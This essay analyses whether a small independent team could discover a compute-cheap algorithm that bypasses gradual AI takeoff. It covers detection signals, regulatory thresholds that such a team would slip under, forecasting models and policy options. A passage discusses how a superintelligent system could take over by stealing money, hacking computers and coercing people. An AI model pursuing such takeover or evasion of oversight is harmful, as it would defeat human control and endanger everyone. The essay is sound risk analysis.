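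A small team would have to pay for the extra chips. If reaching human level cost $2 million, the central brain-based estimate, 30 to 300 times as much compute would cost $60 million to $600 million. Greenblatt expects general AI to progress more slowly than AlphaZero did around the level of top humans, gaining about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. If that rate held across the whole gap, the team would need about 38,000 times as much compute, which would cost over $75 billion. It would have to improve the algorithm first or find a very rich partner, and either would give other people more time.

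Go also had an unusually good training environment. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days. Nobody can simulate running a company nearly as well, so a general system might learn more slowly.

Two years passed between AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui and the publication of AlphaGo Zero, which matches the top of Byrnes's zero-to-two-year range. Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs, and a new algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that this comparison implies language models will do a large share of human work first, and that the new algorithm will then need a year or two and enormous computing resources to beat the best humans. The history of Go therefore supports the idea that the last stage could be quick, but it is a poor precedent for a few people with one computer.

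### Signs that a small team would give off

Papers would probably be the earliest sign. Byrnes expects the important work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code. But few readers would recognise the right paper, for the reasons above. Outsiders could better judge a method by testing whether its advantage grows across several model sizes, which takes little compute if the code is public.

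Replications are more reliable because they show that the result doesn't depend on a mistake or on careful tuning by its inventors. They can also come very quickly, as TinyZero did within about a week of DeepSeek's R1. But by the time a replication confirms a discovery, anyone can use the method, so it is too late to contain it.

Hiring gives less warning. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, DeepMind hired him to help improve it, and an observer could have inferred that DeepMind was serious about the next match. But a team of six can finish its work without hiring anyone. Famous researchers attract much more attention when they leave large companies, but several have left recently, and their new companies can't all be about to succeed.

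A sudden increase in chip rental would be a stronger clue. Going from eight GPUs to 1,000 suggests that a team trusts its small experiments enough to risk $2 million. The cloud company would see the order, but start-ups training ordinary models place similar orders, and the company normally wouldn't know what algorithm a customer was using. The order would also come late, perhaps a month before training finished. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card is enough, there would be no order.

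Secrecy can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Silence is harder to interpret in AI because frontier labs already keep many of their methods private. Researchers also routinely wait for a journal to publish their results, as DeepMind did when it kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui quiet for three months.

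A combination of these signs would be much more informative than any one alone. If a group published an odd method that improved with scale, then stopped publishing and rented 1,000 chips, that would be worth investigating. But rental records are private, so it's unlikely that anyone would connect them to the papers in time.

### Which rules would apply

Current AI laws mostly identify powerful models by training compute and powerful developers by revenue. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

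California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers, also defined by a $500 million revenue test, to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

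Imagine six people in San Francisco with $5 million from investors and no revenue. They rent 1,000 H100s for 29 days, train a human-level system with 10²⁴ FLOP and tell nobody:

| Rule | Test | The team | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP, under the Commission's guidelines, and release in the EU | Ten times the compute, but no release | None yet |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | A tenth of the compute | None yet |
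| SB 53, incident reports | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | A hundredth of the compute | None |
| SB 53, safety framework | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Fails both tests | None |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue | No revenue | None |

If the team released the model in Europe, they would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission could also designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. That power is the most useful here, but officials would first have to know what the model could do.

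The team might still cross the thresholds later. On Greenblatt's estimate for Go, taking the system far beyond human level would need 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That whole range is above the EU threshold, and its upper end is above California's. The EU duties would apply if the team planned to release the model in the EU. Above California's threshold, SB 53's incident reporting would apply whatever the team's revenue. On Byrnes's estimate, training would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 1/4,000 of the EU threshold and 1/40,000 of California's.

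Lowering the thresholds would help only up to a point. If the new algorithm were a thousand times as efficient as today's, 10²² FLOP would yield as much capability as 10²⁵ does now. A threshold that low would cover GPT-3 and many newer models that pose little danger, but would still miss the system Byrnes expects.

If the same six people worked at a frontier lab, the company would probably have a published safety framework and a duty to report critical incidents. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. None of these laws requires a company to announce that it has found a better learning algorithm, but a colleague could report a dangerous system built with it.

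## How would such a discovery change takeoff scenarios?

In most takeoff models, researchers and chips produce better algorithms, which make AI more efficient at a rate that changes gradually. A discovery by a small outside team doesn't fit such a model, and forecasters mostly leave it out.

### New algorithms in takeoff models

The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins with a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the programming in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best human engineer. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that training runs get no larger after that point. They estimate how long people would need for each later stage without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work:

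| Milestone | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Speedup of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25× |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250× |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000× |

If the speedup averages about 12 over the first stage, four years of work takes four months. The median forecast for all three stages together is about a year, but the 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years.

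Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for a missing learning algorithm. They give a 30% chance that the step from coder to researcher is a scientific problem, for example because existing methods need too much data. People alone would then need about five years to solve it, and the same speedup cuts that to five months. In this forecast, the need for a new algorithm briefly delays the leading company, and nobody outside the company finds the algorithm first.

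AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast eight months later. It follows one leading company and calculates its progress from coding labour, compute and research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). With median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years.

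The model doesn't include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the trend, though Kokotajlo wonders whether it should. He expects such shifts to come soon after automation has greatly sped up research, in which case they would happen inside the labs.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, as the AI Futures Project describes it, divides AI research into many tasks. AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's later work with Houlden asks whether software progress could keep accelerating without more chips. That depends on the returns to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In a simple version where AI labour grows in step with efficiency:

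length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/returns − 1)

With returns of 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates, whereas with returns of 0.8 each takes 19% longer. The *AI 2027* model had returns close to 2. Its successor's median case is close to 0.8 if only research taste improves, although doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations.

A small team's discovery could be represented in these models in two ways. It could multiply efficiency once, after which progress continues at its old pace. Greenblatt equates two years of overall AI progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, so a company that adopted a 400-fold better algorithm would jump two years ahead. The discovery could also make new easy improvements available, which would raise the returns to research. Byrnes expects both effects, but none of these models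 includes a random jump of either kind.

The models' assumptions about smooth progress may also be wrong. Because many past algorithms worked better at larger scale, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was rising, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. A takeoff without larger training runs could therefore be slower than the past trend implies. Much larger runs could make takeoff faster than the trend implies, because they may make entirely different algorithms feasible.

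### Four routes to a breakthrough

The effect of a new algorithm depends on who finds it and how much compute it needs. These are rough judgements:

| Who finds it | Likely speed | Who has it | Room for government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team inside a frontier lab | Weeks to months | One company, then a few rivals | Good, if the company tells officials |
| Independent team, large compute needed | Months to years | The team and whoever supplies the chips | Good, because huge training runs are hard to hide |
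| Independent team, little compute needed | Weeks to two years | One team, then perhaps tens of thousands of groups | Very little |
| Automated researchers | Months to several years | A few frontier labs | Moderate, because governments know the labs but may have little time |

A discovery inside a frontier lab could cause the most abrupt jump, because the inventors could try it on a hundred thousand chips within weeks, while an independent team might have a thousand. It would still be a small team's discovery, but the company's managers would decide what to do with it, and governments would know which company to contact.

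An independent team whose method needs a lot of compute would have to sell itself to a frontier lab, as the AlexNet team did, or raise a billion dollars. Either would take time, and investors would ask how the method works.

Only an independent team whose method needs little compute would bypass automated research completely. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects such a team to reach superintelligence before it releases any product. The team would have little need to earn money because training would be cheap, and an engineer preparing a weak version for customers could be improving it instead. Superintelligence would then appear in a world much like today's.

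People would lose several advantages of a gradual takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, developers can test AIs slightly below human level and win over governments. The drawback of a gradual takeoff is that the outcome depends on competition among many companies and countries, which nobody fully controls.

Automated researchers might also help with safety before they become superintelligent. Byrnes doubts that the new kind of AI could do this. He thinks that by the time it understood enough to contribute to safety research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier, since its developers would have nearly done so already.

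Byrnes also expects the first such system to be able to overpower every competitor. Christiano has suggested that safe AI systems could gradually use up the opportunities a dangerous one would need, such as poorly secured chips and unclaimed profits. Byrnes replies that a far more intelligent system would find opportunities its predecessors had missed. He thinks a few intermediate generations wouldn't help, because at least one step between them would still be enormous.

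One commenter objects that even a superintelligence would depend on human supply chains for chips, electricity and robots, and that developing technology to replace them would take at least a year of physical experiments. Byrnes answers that the system could steal money, break into computers, and hire or threaten people within weeks. The commenter's point makes a takeover within days less plausible, and a year of dependence would give governments time to act. But governments would have to notice the system first, and by then it might control the people and computers they relied on.

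### A rough probability for the full bypass

A simple formula gives the chance that an independent team finds a cheap step change in time:

chance = 1 − exp(−r × q × s × T)

Here r is the number of step changes per year, q is the share that come from independent small teams, and s is the share of those that need little compute. T is the number of years before automated research dominates. The product r × q × s × T is the expected number of such discoveries, and the formula converts it into the chance of at least one.

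The inputs are illustrative. With r = 0.3, q = 0.2, s = 0.2 and T = 5, the expected number is 0.06 and the chance is about 6%. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Assumption | r | q | s | T | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 6% |
| Automated research dominates after one year | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1% |
| Automated research dominates after ten years | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 11% |
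| Independent teams make half of all step changes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 14% |
| Every famous advance since 2012 counts | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 49% |
| All inputs unfavourable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2% |

The 49% is too high, because many of those famous advances were probably not step changes, and independent teams made none of the last six. The longer record since 1986, which includes two suitable discoveries, gives about 22% over five years. The starting values are lower because research has since moved into large companies.

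T is also very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) puts the median date for more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032, about six years away. METR chose conservative assumptions and published the forecast in February, before it measured the acceleration at Anthropic. If Todd's extrapolation for Claude is right, T is closer to one year.

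These figures cover step changes, which can fall well short of superintelligence. AlexNet was one, but it only labelled photographs. Starting with r = 0.3 implies a 78% chance of at least one step change somewhere within five years, whereas Greenblatt gives only a 10% chance of a sudden algorithmic jump worth two years of overall AI progress before AI research is fully automated. If we use that 10% and leave the two shares unchanged, the chance that an independent team makes such a jump cheaply falls to about 0.4%. Even a two-year jump might not come close to superintelligence.

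Jumps as large as Byrnes imagines may be even rarer. At Grace's average rate for jumps of more than a century of progress, a given technology has a 0.5% chance of such a jump over a five-year period, regardless of who makes it.

The shares may not carry over either. Greenblatt puts 3% on a small team going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence on fewer than 32 H100s, which is much higher than 0.4%. He must think that very large jumps are more likely than ordinary ones to come from small teams with little hardware. That would make sense if only an unusually efficient algorithm could cause such a jump. He also says the 3% isn't a stable view, and that he would go slightly higher in a formal forecast out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

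Byrnes would reject the calculation because he thinks one particular algorithm is waiting to be found. In June 2025 he guessed that it would take "probably 5 to 25 years". If we spread the probability evenly from mid-2030 to mid-2050, there is about a 12% chance that someone finds it by late 2032. A reader who gave Byrnes's theory a one in four chance of being right would put the chance at about 3%.

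### Caps on training runs

One way to slow AI is to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a run at the limit in five years would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. They therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, a step they call "controversial and normally a bad idea".

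Forethought argues that such a cap would work better than its drafters expect. If most improvements pay off only in larger runs, a cap also limits the benefits of new algorithms. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of tripling every year, five years of progress would raise it about 24-fold instead of 243-fold. Even 24-fold may be too high, because the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the switch to the transformer. The case for restricting research would then be weaker.

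The same argument counts against plans that let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. *AI 2040*, for instance, proposes such a plan, with the largest training runs growing from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought thinks the larger runs would make good algorithms too obvious to miss. If nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM about a hundredfold with today's compute.

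This reasoning is convincing for algorithms that resemble the transformer, but a full bypass requires an algorithm that doesn't. The central brain-based estimate for training a human-level system is 10²⁴ FLOP, exactly the proposed cap. Byrnes's estimate, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, is about 50 times lower. A cap could still make a full bypass less dangerous by stopping the team from scaling its system far beyond human level, if that takes much more compute. But it would also give thousands of researchers a reason to look for methods that work in small runs, which could make a bypass more likely.

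### Research bans

Byrnes is pessimistic about restricting the research itself. He considers a ban on small experiments and published code too unlikely to be worth discussing. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but according to Byrnes, the restrictions completely failed to stop it from spreading, and a court found them unconstitutional.

Enforcement would be extremely hard. Byrnes expects researchers to train the new system on something like ten H100s, which are cheap and widely available. Once the method is known, knowing the location of every giant data centre would help a government only slightly. He thinks a ban on closed-source AI would make takeoff even faster, because everyone would get the method at once.

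Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who are developing alternatives. These researchers can agree that language models are unsafe, then present their own method as more controllable or easier to interpret. He thinks most of them are sincere, which would make them more persuasive to regulators.

Byrnes's pessimism about bans is better founded than his pessimism about regulation in general, which depends on the new method needing almost no compute. If it needs 10²⁷ FLOP at first, as Cotra guessed, governments could control it through a few large data centres. Byrnes supports some modest measures, such as assuring companies that antitrust law allows them to cooperate on safety. He also wants researchers to develop safety methods and tests now, while the next paradigm still looks irrelevant, because there may be no time once it looks important.

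### Whether slowdowns at the labs help outsiders

If frontier labs slow down, automated research takes longer to dominate and T grows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

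These delays are too short to change outsiders' chances much. With the starting values above, outsiders have about a 1.2% chance of success per year, so an extra six weeks adds about 0.14 percentage points. The effect may be far smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which would add less than 0.01 percentage points.

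Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. If the next algorithm needs little compute, the company would find it through that research. Outsiders may even fall behind, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Independent researchers would have to keep using older models while the company's staff had better ones.

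A two-year halt at every frontier lab would raise T from five to seven years and the chance of a full bypass from about 6% to 8%, if nothing else changed. But researchers who could no longer train large models might start their own companies or turn to methods that work on a few chips, and either would raise the chance further. A halt that covered only the largest training runs would therefore delay automated research but make a discovery by outsiders somewhat more likely.
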